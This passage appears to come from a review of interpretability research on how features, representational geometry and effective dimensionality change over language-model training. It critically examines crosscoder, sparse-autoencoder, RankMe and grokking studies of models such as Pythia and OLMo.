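The sharp turn probably comes from measuring the features' directions before they have formed, rather than from a dramatic reorganisation. The comparison covers features that emerge around step 1,000, and their decoder vectors are close to zero before then. A vector that short still has a direction, but little in the activations determines it. When the feature emerges, its vector moves from a largely arbitrary direction to a meaningful one, which registers as a turn of nearly 90 degrees.

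The gradual turning afterwards is more interesting because it happens while the feature is strong. It agrees with the drift that Xu and colleagues found by a different method. However, a crosscoder can't show that the firing pattern settled first, because it uses the same pattern at every checkpoint.

Ge and colleagues also found a case where the firing pattern changed. Three features responded to long stretches of repeated text and had similar directions, but each existed for a separate period of training, and as one disappeared another replaced it. After step 2,000 there was almost exactly one such feature at each checkpoint. The total number of these features increased as the crosscoder was enlarged from 6,144 to 98,304 features.

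The births and deaths in this example were partly a result of the crosscoder's size. A small crosscoder represents the concept with one long-lived feature, while a large one can give each version of the concept its own feature. Ge and colleagues say this splitting is rare and happens mostly to features that fire often. It seems to reflect a real but subtle change in what activates the feature, which the crosscoder exaggerates by replacing one feature with another.

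### From features to performance

Ge and colleagues then tested which features the smaller model used to choose between "is" and "are" in sentences like "The teachers near the desk are". They estimated each feature's contribution by multiplying its strength by the gradient of the model's preference for the right verb. They averaged the gradient over ten strengths, ranging from those in the original sentence to those in a version with the noun switched between singular and plural, so that the estimate depended less on any one point.

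Features for plural nouns became important first. Features that mark the phrase between noun and verb ("near the desk") came later, and three of these were the largest contributor at different times. At each checkpoint, removing a few tens of features disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only those features usually restored it. The top features alone weren't sufficient for a task that involved working out which of two people receives an object.

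The ablations show that the model at a given checkpoint relies on these features. Ge and colleagues go further and describe causal connections between the evolution of features and performance, which only an altered training run could establish. The turnover among the three features still suggests that the model changed how it handled the intervening phrase while continuing to solve the task.

### Features used for agreement

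Bayazit and colleagues looked for such changes by comparing a few checkpoints chosen around jumps in performance. They studied Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM, each with about 1 billion parameters. The Pythia checkpoints came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training (about steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000).

For each crosscoder feature and checkpoint, they estimated an indirect effect: how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if the feature were set to zero. They then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the total over all of them. For three checkpoints, the relative indirect effect is

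$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{|\text{IE}_1| + |\text{IE}_2| + |\text{IE}_3|}$$

Feature 10523 in the Pythia crosscoder fires on plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". Of its total effect on agreement across the three checkpoints, 2% is at 1 billion tokens, 68% at 4 billion and 30% at 286 billion. The model hardly used the feature at the first checkpoint, relied on it most at the second, and relied on it less than half as much by the third.

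These numbers are shares, so they don't measure how important the feature was in absolute terms. Effects of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 have the same RelIE as effects ten times larger. The formula also ignores sign, so a feature that helps agreement at one checkpoint and harms it equally at another would appear to play the same role at both.

Within those limits, RelIE works well. Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most important features one at a time and checked whether RelIE predicted which checkpoint each removal would harm more. The rank correlation was about 0.95 for both Pythia and OLMo. Relative decoder length, which doesn't depend on the task, had lower correlations, 0.79 for Pythia and 0.84 for OLMo.

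Pythia's accuracy on agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion and then stayed about the same, but the features behind it kept changing. At 1 billion tokens, many responded to particular words or endings, such as "woman" or "-ists". Some features that were important at the end had almost no effect earlier, including one for prepositions with values of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. If a model has acquired agreement once it behaves correctly, this is evidence that its representations reorganised afterwards.

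Some of the turnover may come from the crosscoder, as with the features for repeated text. In OLMo, features 675 and 10692 both detect regular plural nouns, but 675 has an effect only at 4 billion tokens and 10692 only at 33 billion. The crosscoder may have split one concept into two features. Adding their effects together before calculating RelIE would show whether the model's reliance on regular plurals really changed.

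The crosscoder also reconstructs activations least accurately at the final checkpoint, so an important late feature could easily be missing from the comparison. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens but by 0.54 at 286 billion.

Bayazit and colleagues compared BLOOM's ten most important features for agreement in each of several languages. French, English, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of these features at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although the model performed similarly at both points. This suggests that the model went on merging its representations of different languages after it had learned the task. The merging wasn't uniform, however. A feature for relative pronouns in several languages, including "who" and "que", already had about a third of its effect at 6 billion tokens.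 Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of those responded to punctuation or brackets.

### "Function precedes direction"

Stecher and colleagues state most clearly that a feature forms before its geometry settles. They call a feature's firing pattern its function, and claim that function is largely fixed within the first 1% of training, while the feature's direction takes most of the remaining training to settle.

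They trained SAEs on four layers of the Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, at seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). They then selected features with stable matches in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, which left 51 features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one. They call these features the carrier scaffold, but I will call them persistent features.

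By step 1,000, 37 of the 51 features and 29 of the 49 were already present. Their firing patterns at that point correlated strongly with their final ones, but their decoder directions were close to random relative to their final directions. They moved toward those final directions over the rest of training.

Stecher and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict, from how features fired at step 1,000, which ones would persist. Its AUC was 0.80 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. An AUC of 0.80 means that if we pick at random one feature that will persist and one that won't, the classifier scores the persistent one higher 80% of the time.

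Finally, they tested whether the later directions matter. In the final SAE, they replaced each persistent feature's decoder direction with its direction from step 1,000 and measured the increase in the model's loss. The table compares this increase with those from other interventions.

| Change to the final SAEs | Extra loss, Pythia-160M | Extra loss, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the persistent features | 0.90 | 0.52 |
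| Use their decoder directions from step 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Use their encoder weights from step 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Remove similarly placed but less persistent features | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Remove features whose firing contains no other feature's | −0.01 | 0.24 |

Stecher and colleagues infer from the second row that the gradual change in direction accounts for most of the persistent features' importance. On their account, training selects the features in its first 1% and optimises each feature's direction over the remaining 99%.

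### The features were selected for stable firing

A feature counted as persistent only if it fired similarly from one checkpoint to the next, so the selection rule itself makes stable firing likely. Because the rule did not require direction to stay similar, we should expect firing to look more stable than direction among the selected features.

The rule doesn't guarantee that a feature fires similarly at step 1,000 and at the end, since small changes could accumulate over several matches. But it removes the features most likely to change this way. In the smaller model, 3,198 features were active at step 1,000, and only 37 of them later qualified. The finding that function is settled by step 1,000 therefore applies to about 1% of the features active at that step.

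Reversing the procedure would be informative. One could match features by decoder direction, keep those whose directions were stable, and measure how much their firing changed. If this produced features whose direction settled before their function, the reported order would depend heavily on the choice of matching rule.

The selection rule also affects how early the features appear to form. Stecher and colleagues report that a stricter rule strengthens the result. Among features present at five or more of the six checkpoints, 86% existed by step 1,000, as did 100% of those present at all six. But the 100% is true by definition, because step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints. Even under the original rule, a persistent feature has to appear by step 40,000, because otherwise fewer than four checkpoints are left.

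The small amount of SAE training data is another reason for caution. The SAEs for the smaller model had 49,152 possible features, of which 32 could be active on each token. They were trained for 4,000 steps of 64 tokens, or 256,000 tokens in total, which gives an average of about 170 activations per feature. By comparison, Ge and colleagues trained their crosscoders on 800 million tokens. Stecher and colleagues also ran checks with more SAE training and with other random starts, and the number of persistent features varied by at most 12% between starts. But the number of features can be stable even if their directions aren't reproducible.

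### How similar would two SAEs be at the same checkpoint?

The other half of the claim, that directions change a great deal, needs a baseline. Xu and colleagues note that two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features. Suppose we train two SAEs at step 143,000 and pair the features that fire on similar inputs. If the paired directions have an average cosine of 0.95, then an average near zero between steps 1,000 and 143,000 must reflect a real difference between the checkpoints. With a baseline of 0.3, much of the apparent change could be disagreement between SAEs.

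The study has a partial substitute for this baseline. The SAEs at steps 120,000 and 143,000 were also trained separately, and by then the directions had moved much closer to their final values. Separate SAEs can therefore learn similar directions to some extent, at least late in training. The directions might be less similar at step 1,000, when the model's features are less distinct, so training a second SAE at every checkpoint would be best.

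Swapping in the old directions doesn't settle the matter. All decoder directions in these SAEs have length 1. If a feature contributes a vector of length $f$, removing it leaves an error of about $f$. If we instead point the contribution in an unrelated direction, at right angles to the correct one, the error is

$$\sqrt{f^2 + f^2} \approx 1.41f$$

So any unrelated direction should do somewhat more damage than removing the feature, and this happened in both models. The result confirms that the directions from step 1,000 are wrong for the final model. It doesn't show why, since directions from a poorly matched SAE at the same checkpoint might do similar damage. Random directions and directions from a second SAE at step 143,000 would both be useful controls.

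### What the classifier predicts

Persistent features are so rare that most of the features the classifier selects are not persistent, even with an AUC of 0.80. In the smaller model, only 4 of its top 37 selections were correct, a precision of 10.8%, which is about nine times better than random selection. Among its top 370 selections, 4.6% were correct. These included about 17 of the 37 persistent features and some 350 false positives.

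The classifier's most useful input was how broadly a feature fires. Broad features may persist because they are more important to the model, as Stecher and colleagues suggest. But they may also be easier for any SAE to find again, because it has more examples of them to learn from. If the same classifier could predict which features a second SAE would find at step 1,000, its predictions would reflect reproducibility rather than the start of a developmental path.

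The study's survival figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports that in the smaller model, 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 survive to the end, which would be about 340 features. Yet only 37 are present at every checkpoint.

The classifier uses only firing, so it doesn't test whether function comes before direction either. Its success shows that firing at step 1,000 carries some information about the future. A second classifier that used decoder directions could show whether they carry less.

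### Few of the important features are concepts

Stecher and colleagues count a feature as active only if it fires on at least 100 of the 20,000 sampled tokens (0.5%). A feature that fired only on birds would need about 100 mentions of birds in the sample to qualify. This threshold limits the study to very common patterns and would exclude most of the noun categories in the OLMo-7B study.

A language model labelled the smaller model's 51 persistent features based on the tokens that activated them most. It labelled 32 with high or medium confidence, including one for words that introduce a contrast at the start of a sentence. The other 19 responded mostly to fragments of characters, encoding errors and similar material.

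Removing the 19 unclear features raised the loss by 0.91, with a very wide interval of 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the 32 interpretable ones raised it by 0.001, with an interval that includes zero. Stecher and colleagues argue that their scaffold is not merely an effect of tokenization, because the interpretable features still meet every criterion for belonging to it. But those criteria concern how consistently a feature fires, and the evidence that the persistent features matter to the smaller model's predictions comes almost entirely from the 19 that are hardest to describe as concepts.

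## The dimensionality of the whole representation during training

Some researchers measure how many dimensions the activations occupy in total, rather than using probes or sparse autoencoders to look for something specific in them, and track that number through training. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) argues that this number collapses and recovers before a model acquires a difficult ability. The geometric change would then come before the ability, the reverse of the order reported for OLMo-7B.

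### Three ways to count dimensions

RankMe measures the effective rank of the activations. It divides their total spread into shares, one for each independent direction, and takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares. The result is 4 when the spread is divided equally among four directions and close to 1 when one direction dominates.

Researchers compute the shares from different quantities. Billa uses the singular values of the activation matrix. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values if the activations are centred. Squaring increases the largest direction's share, so the same activations can get quite different scores.

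| Singular values | RankMe from singular values | RankMe from eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 100, 1, 1, 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Li and colleagues also measure eigenspectrum decay, which is how quickly the eigenvalues shrink from largest to smallest, by fitting a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and with $\alpha = 2$ it is a hundredth. A larger $\alpha$ means fewer directions hold most of the variance, so $\alpha$ usually rises when RankMe falls.

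Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to say where a point is within the data. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle locates each of them, but the circle extends in two directions and has a RankMe of 2. A common estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours:

$$\text{ID} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{r_2(x_i)}{r_1(x_i)}\right)^{-1}$$

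In high dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is hardly further away than its nearest. When the log-ratio of the two distances averages 0.5, the estimated dimension is 2, and when it averages 0.05, the estimate is 20.

### An early peak in a protein model

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) measured the intrinsic dimension of each layer of ESM-2, a transformer trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. In the fully trained 650-million-parameter model, the dimension rises to about 25 in the first third of the layers, falls to a long plateau between 5 and 7, and rises again near the output.

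This model's weights were available at five points in training. At step 10,000 the early peak had already formed, while the later layers still looked much like those of an untrained network. Most of the compression in the plateau layers happened between steps 10,000 and 30,000. A transformer trained on images also developed its early peak before its low point.

The finished protein model best represents remote homology, a relation between proteins that share an ancestor and a structure but have very different sequences, in its compressed layers. Valeriani and colleagues describe the learning of homology and the compression as closely related. But the homology result compares layers in finished models, so it doesn't show when the model learned homology, which might have been detectable in the same layers before they were compressed.

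### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li and colleagues looked for similar changes in language models. They ran 15,000 passages of web text through checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia, and recorded the last layer's vector at the final token of each passage. The loss fell almost steadily, but RankMe fell, rose and then fell again.

| Phase | RankMe | Behaviour linked to the phase |
|---|---|---|
| "Warmup" | collapses while the learning rate is still rising | repetitive text that ignores the prompt |
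| "Entropy-seeking" | grows two- to threefold | predictions increasingly match short word sequences in the training data |
| "Compression-seeking" | falls as variance concentrates in the leading directions | large improvement on factual questions |

The intermediate layers followed the same pattern. The sequence may continue, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

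The early collapse may happen because a model that predicts the same token frequencies in every context needs only one final vector. Wang and colleagues found that the predictions of two Pythia models were closest to single-token frequencies at steps 128 and 256, and Billa found that RankMe reached its minimum in Pythia between steps 32 and 256. If the two results are connected, then at the time of the collapse the model has learned which tokens are common but not yet much about context.

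To measure memorisation in the later phases, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of an n-gram model. The n-gram model finds the longest run of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. In almost 90% of cases, the run was no more than five tokens long. The correlation between the two models' predictions peaked late in the expansion phase.

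Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options, improved suddenly and mostly during compression. Li and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA depends on using longer contexts. But its questions are short and largely test recall, so accuracy could also have improved late because the model was slow to learn rare facts.

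Li and colleagues report that RankMe correlated negatively with SciQ accuracy in six models, with coefficients from −0.62 to −0.89. Accuracy also rose during the expansion, when RankMe was rising, so these correlations don't mean that compression is needed for better answers. Any quantity that declines over most of a long run will correlate negatively with a score that improves over the same period. Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational".

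One ablation gives a better idea of how RankMe relates to ability. Removing the ten directions with the most variance from the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model barely changed its SciQ accuracy, which went from 0.838 to 0.849. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 0.225, about chance with four options. Li and colleagues conclude that the model needs the whole spectrum, and that this justifies a measure based on all of it. But RankMe depends heavily on the leading directions, and the model did not need the top ten for SciQ. If the variance along those ten grew and nothing else changed, RankMe would fall even though everything SciQ accuracy depends on had stayed the same.

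Li and colleagues also reproduced the three phases in a small linear model with fewer dimensions than classes and some classes much more common than others. The common classes separated during the collapse, the model became more confident about them during the expansion, and the rare classes separated during the compression. The compression disappeared when they made all the classes equally common, gave the model enough dimensions for every class, or replaced the usual loss with squared error.

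If language models work the same way, whether a concept forms before the compression depends on how common it is. *Bird* might form well before RankMe starts to fall, and *cassowary* might form while it is falling.

### Six models and eight algorithmic tasks

Billa tested whether geometric changes reliably come before particular abilities, which Li and colleagues didn't test. The tasks were simple enough that it was clear exactly when a model could do them. The six transformers ranged from 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each learned eight tasks at once, including copying digits, sorting and multiplication, at three levels of difficulty. Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps and less often afterwards.

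A model counts as having acquired a task at the first checkpoint where it answers at least half the examples correctly and keeps doing so for three checkpoints in a row. By this rule, models acquired the task in 142 of the 144 combinations of model, task and difficulty. The table gives the training steps at which they acquired some of the tasks at medium difficulty.

| Task | Group | 405K parameters | 7.4M | 85M | 151M |
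|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | easy | 700 | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| Parity (odd or even number of ones) | easy | 900 | 3,700 | 600 | 900 |
| Sorting | easy | 1,100 | 900 | 900 | 500 |
| Addition | hard | 5,700 | 3,900 | 3,500 | 2,600 |
| Remainder after division | hard | 6,500 | 5,000 | 3,600 | 3,500 |
| Multiplication | hard | 6,900 | 4,700 | 3,500 | 3,400 |

For each task, Billa computed RankMe from the last layer's activations on 200 examples of that task alone. RankMe dropped sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps for every task and model size, then recovered. The layers nearest the output collapsed most. For example, on the remainder task in the 25-million-parameter model, RankMe's minimum was 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last.

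How far the dimensionality fell depended on the task. For remainders, the minimum was about 2 at all six model sizes. Billa attributes this to the task's cyclical structure, since remainders can be arranged around a circle. For multiplication, the minimum was higher in larger models.

Billa calls RankMe a precursor if it reaches its minimum before the model acquires the task. At medium difficulty, this happened for all three hard tasks at all six model sizes with all three random seeds, or 54 cases out of 54. The larger models acquired the easy tasks during the collapse in RankMe, so those tasks showed no gap between the minimum and acquisition.

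### Could the probes already read the answers?

Billa also fitted linear probes to predict the correct next character of the answer. At the last checkpoint before acquisition, the probes did well on every task, while the models still got fewer than about half their answers right. Billa concludes that the models contained information about the answers before they could use it.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the probe is scored on single characters and the model on whole answers. In the smallest model, the probe got 76% of the characters in multiplication answers right, and the model got 44% of the answers right. These scores could reflect the same level of knowledge, because 76% accuracy on characters would give $0.76^3$, or 44%, accuracy on whole answers if each answer had three characters and the errors were independent.

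For parity, the answers are the words ODD and EVEN, spelled one letter at a time. Guessing the first letter and filling in the rest would get six out of seven letters right on average, or 86%. The probe for the smallest model got 87%. Billa acknowledges that the probes can learn part of the mapping even when the model's weights are random, but doesn't subtract the score of a control probe.

The evidence from copying is more convincing. In the smallest model, the probe got 81% of characters right on five-digit answers, which would correspond to getting about 35% of whole answers right, but the model itself got almost none right. The last layer therefore seems to have held information that the model wasn't yet using.

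### An early event comes before everything late

The main problem with the precursor result is that the collapse happens at about the same time for every task. Billa divides tasks into easy and hard partly by when models acquire them, and the hard ones "take thousands to tens of thousands of steps". At medium difficulty, no model acquired a hard task before step 2,600, and the collapse was over by about step 1,000. The collapse would therefore precede acquisition of these hard tasks 100% of the time even if it had nothing to do with them.

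To see how little the rate depends on geometry, we can replace the collapse with something unrelated to any task. In all of Billa's runs, the learning rate rises for the first 1,000 steps. The end of this rise comes before all 18 acquisitions of hard tasks at medium difficulty, so it too has a precursor rate of 100%. The agreement continues when the easier and harder versions of the same tasks are included:

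| Model size | RankMe minimum comes before acquisition | Step 1,000 comes before acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| 405K | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8M | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4M | 100% | 100% |
| 25M | 89% | 89% |
| 85M | 89% | 89% |

Billa's comparison with other measures also suggests that a measure gets a high rate if its event happens early enough. In the smallest model, two measures of the loss and its gradients had a rate of 100% on hard tasks too, although they were noisy. The effective rank of the gradients had a rate of only 38%, because its minimum usually fell between steps 5,700 and 9,400.

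Billa looks for the RankMe minimum only in the first 10,000 steps, so the minimum is bound to precede acquisition for the slowest tasks, such as one acquired at step 43,000. Billa describes the order as collapse, recovery and then ability, but the 100% figure covers only the timing of the minimum. In the layer-by-layer results, Billa even describes the last layer as still compressed after acquisition, while the middle layers recover.

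Two of the robustness checks vary the definition of acquisition. The rate stayed at 100% when Billa varied the accuracy threshold from 30% to 70%, and when Billa required the accuracy to last for five or ten checkpoints instead of three. These checks show that the result doesn't depend on the exact definition, but they couldn't have exposed this problem, because all the resulting dates are still well after the collapse.

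A useful precursor should also distinguish tasks a model will learn from those it won't, or predict which it will learn sooner. Billa finds that RankMe at the minimum separates easy tasks from hard ones, but predicts the order in which the model learns tasks within each group no better than chance.

Changing when the collapse happens would be more informative. Raising the learning rate over 5,000 steps instead of 1,000 might delay the collapse, and one could then check whether acquisition was delayed by the same amount. A matching delay still wouldn't prove that one causes the other, since a slower rise in the learning rate could delay everything. But if the collapse came later and acquisition didn't, the case for a link would be much weaker.

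Billa tried one intervention, freezing one layer of the smallest model for the first 1,000 steps. Freezing the output layer delayed learning of the hardest addition task from step 19,500 to step 33,500, while freezing the input layer brought it forward to step 11,500. With another seed, freezing either layer delayed it. The baseline is also unstable, since an unfrozen model of the same size learned the task at step 19,500 here but at step 7,500 in the main experiment. Billa rightly doesn't treat the experiment as reliable causal evidence.

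### When the predictions start to improve

Dating acquisition by the log-probability of the correct answer can reverse the order. This log-probability can rise long before the correct answer becomes the model's most probable answer. Billa found that it got halfway from its initial to its final value 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%.

The table shows how often RankMe reached its minimum before the model acquired a hard task, with acquisition defined as completing a given share of the total improvement in log-probability.

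| Model size | 25% of the improvement | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405K | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8M | 0% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4M | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 25M | 0% | 33% | 89% | 100% |
| 85M | 0% | 22% | 78% | 100% |
| Typical accuracy at that point | 0–10% | 0–15% | 30–65% | 50–90% |

Billa rejects the early thresholds because the models can't do the tasks yet, which seems right. The vocabulary has 41 characters, so a model that gives each an equal chance has a log-probability of $-\ln 41$, or about −3.7, per character. Once it learns that answers to arithmetic problems consist of digits, this rises to $-\ln 10$, or about −2.3. If the final value is near zero, this rise makes up 38% of the total improvement, even though the model hasn't learned any arithmetic.

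Still, the early thresholds show that the models' predictions had started to improve before RankMe reached its minimum. The data therefore don't support the idea that nothing useful appears in the output until the representation has reorganised.

### A gap of 49,000 steps in Pythia

Billa then looked for the same pattern in three Pythia models. On seven sets of prompts covering abilities such as verb agreement and factual recall, RankMe fell by 50 to 90% early in training and partly recovered. None of the sets showed a gap before the ability appeared, which Billa attributes to the tasks being easy for models of 410 million parameters or more.

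Billa screened seven more benchmarks for a hard task and chose logical deduction, in which the model works out the order of several objects from clues. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, RankMe on these prompts reached its minimum at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. The reported gap of about 49,000 steps is measured from step 1,000 to step 50,000.

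Under the 50% rule used for the small models, the gap would instead be about 142,000 steps, but it would end at the last checkpoint, so there is no way to tell whether the accuracy would have lasted. The early score is also odd, because logical deduction is normally a multiple-choice task, and guessing should score above 0%. Part of the later improvement may come from the model learning to answer in the expected format.

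Billa chose the task because the model learned it late, so a long gap between the collapse at step 32 and learning the task was certain. The smaller 410-million-parameter model is more informative. Its RankMe on the same prompts also reached its minimum at step 32, at a similar value (6.8, compared with 7.8 in the larger model), but its accuracy peaked at 28% and later fell to 4%. This model had the collapse but never acquired the ability, which is hard to reconcile with Billa's claim that RankMe measured on a task's prompts shows whether a model will acquire the ability.

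### Dimensionality, curvature and linguistic roles

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers*, tracked intrinsic dimension, the curvature of the loss and linguistic categories together. They trained transformers with one, two and three layers on 25,000 artificial sentences. They generated each sentence from a frame, an abstract description of an event and its roles, so they knew which words filled roles such as agent (the one who acts) or patient (the one acted on).

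Their curvature score describes how sharply the loss bends when the weights change. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the score is

$$C(H) = \frac{\text{Tr}(H)}{\sqrt{r_\text{eff}}}$$

where $\text{Tr}(H)$ is the total curvature and $r_\text{eff}$ is the effective number of directions that share it, computed in the same way as RankMe. The score is high when the loss bends sharply in a few directions.

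In all three models, curvature peaked early and then fell, while intrinsic dimension, averaged over the layers, rose and levelled off. Aljaafari and colleagues place the transition where the two curves cross, at around step 5,000 in the largest model and after step 30,000 in the smallest. The same general pattern appeared when they removed the feed-forward networks or used only one attention head.

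The step where the curvature and dimension curves cross is a poor way to date a transition, because the two quantities have different units and the crossing depends on how the axes are scaled. Suppose curvature falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 10,000 steps while dimension rises steadily from 0 to 10. If the dimension axis runs from 0 to 10, the lines cross at step 5,000. If it runs from 0 to 20, they cross at about step 6,700. Dating each curve by a stated rule, such as the step where it changes fastest, would avoid this.

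The linguistic measurements do change around the same time. In the largest model, the confidence of the semantic-role probes dipped in the second layer near the crossing and rose in the third. Aljaafari and colleagues interpret this as a handover from one layer to the next. That would be a small example of layer migration, but the dip and the rise could also be unrelated.

Their comparison of probes with outputs is more direct evidence on whether a model acquires a concept before reorganising it. The models soon learned to produce words from the right semantic category, and this accuracy levelled off early, but the probes' confidence kept changing long afterwards. Judged by the models' outputs, the categories had formed before the representations settled. This test is lenient, though, because it counts any word from the right category as correct.

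The changes in confidence also depend on how the probes were fitted. The paper's formula has one probe for each layer and category, with no separate probe for each checkpoint. If Aljaafari and colleagues applied the same probe at every checkpoint, a rotation of the activations would change its confidence even if a newly fitted probe could distinguish the categories equally well.

They had also expected the mutual information between the input and the activations to fall as the models formed abstractions, but their estimates were too unstable to use. They make no causal claim about the measurements that changed together.

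### What RankMe can show about *bird*

RankMe can stay almost constant while a concept changes completely. Suppose the activations have equal variance in 100 directions, and one of those directions separates birds from fish. RankMe, computed from eigenvalues, is then 100. If the variance in the bird direction halves, RankMe falls to 99.8, and if the direction disappears, it falls to 99. That 1% change would be easy to miss, even though the model could no longer tell birds from fish.

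RankMe can also change a lot while the concept stays the same. If 50 of the other directions disappear, RankMe falls to 50, but the representations of birds and fish are as far apart as before and a probe for *bird* works just as well.

Measuring RankMe on one kind of input, as Billa does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Sentences about animals also vary in grammar, length and word frequency, and these may account for most of the variance. In Pythia, random passages of text had the highest RankMe of Billa's seven sets, and few-shot arithmetic had one of the lowest. The ranking was nearly the same in the 160-million and 2.8-billion-parameter models throughout training, although the larger model is presumably much better at the tasks. This suggests RankMe depends more on how varied the prompts are than on what the model can do with them.

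A representation with a very low RankMe can still encode a concept, because a linear probe can read a direction with very little variance if there is little noise along it. When Li and colleagues removed the ten largest directions, the model kept its accuracy on SciQ, so it was evidently using smaller ones.

Whole-space measures are more useful as a check on results about single concepts. If the bird direction turns or the distance between birds and fish shrinks at the same checkpoints where RankMe falls, the change may have affected the whole space and not be specific to birds. Repeating the measurement on unrelated concepts and on random groups of words would show whether *bird* changed more than those did.

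## Small models and altered training runs

When researchers train small models on artificial data, they write the data themselves, so the concept has an exact definition. Some of these runs take less than an hour, so it is easy to repeat them with different random initialisations and check whether concept formation and reorganisation happen in the same order. A researcher who studies *bird* in a model trained on web text has no control over what the training data contains about birds, and rarely has the money to repeat the run.

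Researchers can easily alter a small model's training run and see which later events change, which is the only direct test of whether one event depends on another. Experiments on small models can show that an order of events is possible, but not how common it is in large language models.

### Addition on a clock

The best-known case, from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), is a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 is 37. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

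The model soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on unseen pairs. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues took the finished network apart and worked out how it adds. It turns each number into positions on several circles, and combines the positions of $a$ and $b$ with standard trigonometric identities. The score for a candidate answer $c$ is then approximately

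$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The model used five frequencies: $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would not be enough, because with $k = 14$ alone, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. With all five weighted equally, that wrong answer scores 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

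Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much the model already relied on them at earlier checkpoints. They used a Fourier transform to split each checkpoint's scores into waves, and defined two progress measures.

- Restricted loss keeps only the waves at the five frequencies (and a constant). It is low if the circle method works without help from the rest of the network.
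- Excluded loss removes only those waves, and measures the loss on the training pairs. It is low if the model can answer them from memory. Memorised answers spread thinly over all frequencies, so removing five does little damage.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
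| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The ordinary loss curves stay flat for the 8,000 epochs of the middle phase, while the model gradually replaces memorisation with the circle method. The sudden improvement comes during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues attribute it to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so removes the memorised answers once the circle method makes them unnecessary.

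This somewhat resembles a concept that forms before its geometry sharpens. The weights concentrate on a few frequencies most sharply during cleanup, after the circle method is in place. But restricted loss is still falling then, so the method is still improving, and weight decay seems to drive both changes, which makes it hard to call them separate stages.

As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. If the model had used a sixth frequency at epoch 5,000 and later abandoned it, restricted loss would have treated that frequency as noise. The measures show when the final method appears but could miss an earlier version of it.

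### Counting the characters in a line

A more recent case concerns a geometric structure also found in large models. To predict where a line of text breaks, a model needs a count of the characters already in the line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes how a trained language model represents this count and the line width as two manifolds, which here are smooth curves through activation space. An attention head rotates one curve to line up with the other, which gives a strong signal when the line is nearly full.

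In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari tracked such a curve as it formed in a small transformer. All the lines had the same width, so the model needed only the count to predict line breaks. The curve, with the counts in order along it, emerged as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Because the two appeared together, this result doesn't support the idea that the concept came first.

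Chaudhari also deleted the subspace that holds the count. Early in training this made no difference, but it did more and more damage as the curve approached its final shape. The model therefore came to depend on the count as the curve developed. The lack of early damage is less informative, because a model that can't yet predict line breaks can't get worse at it. And if the deleted subspace came from the finished model, the early deletions might have missed the directions the model was using at the time.

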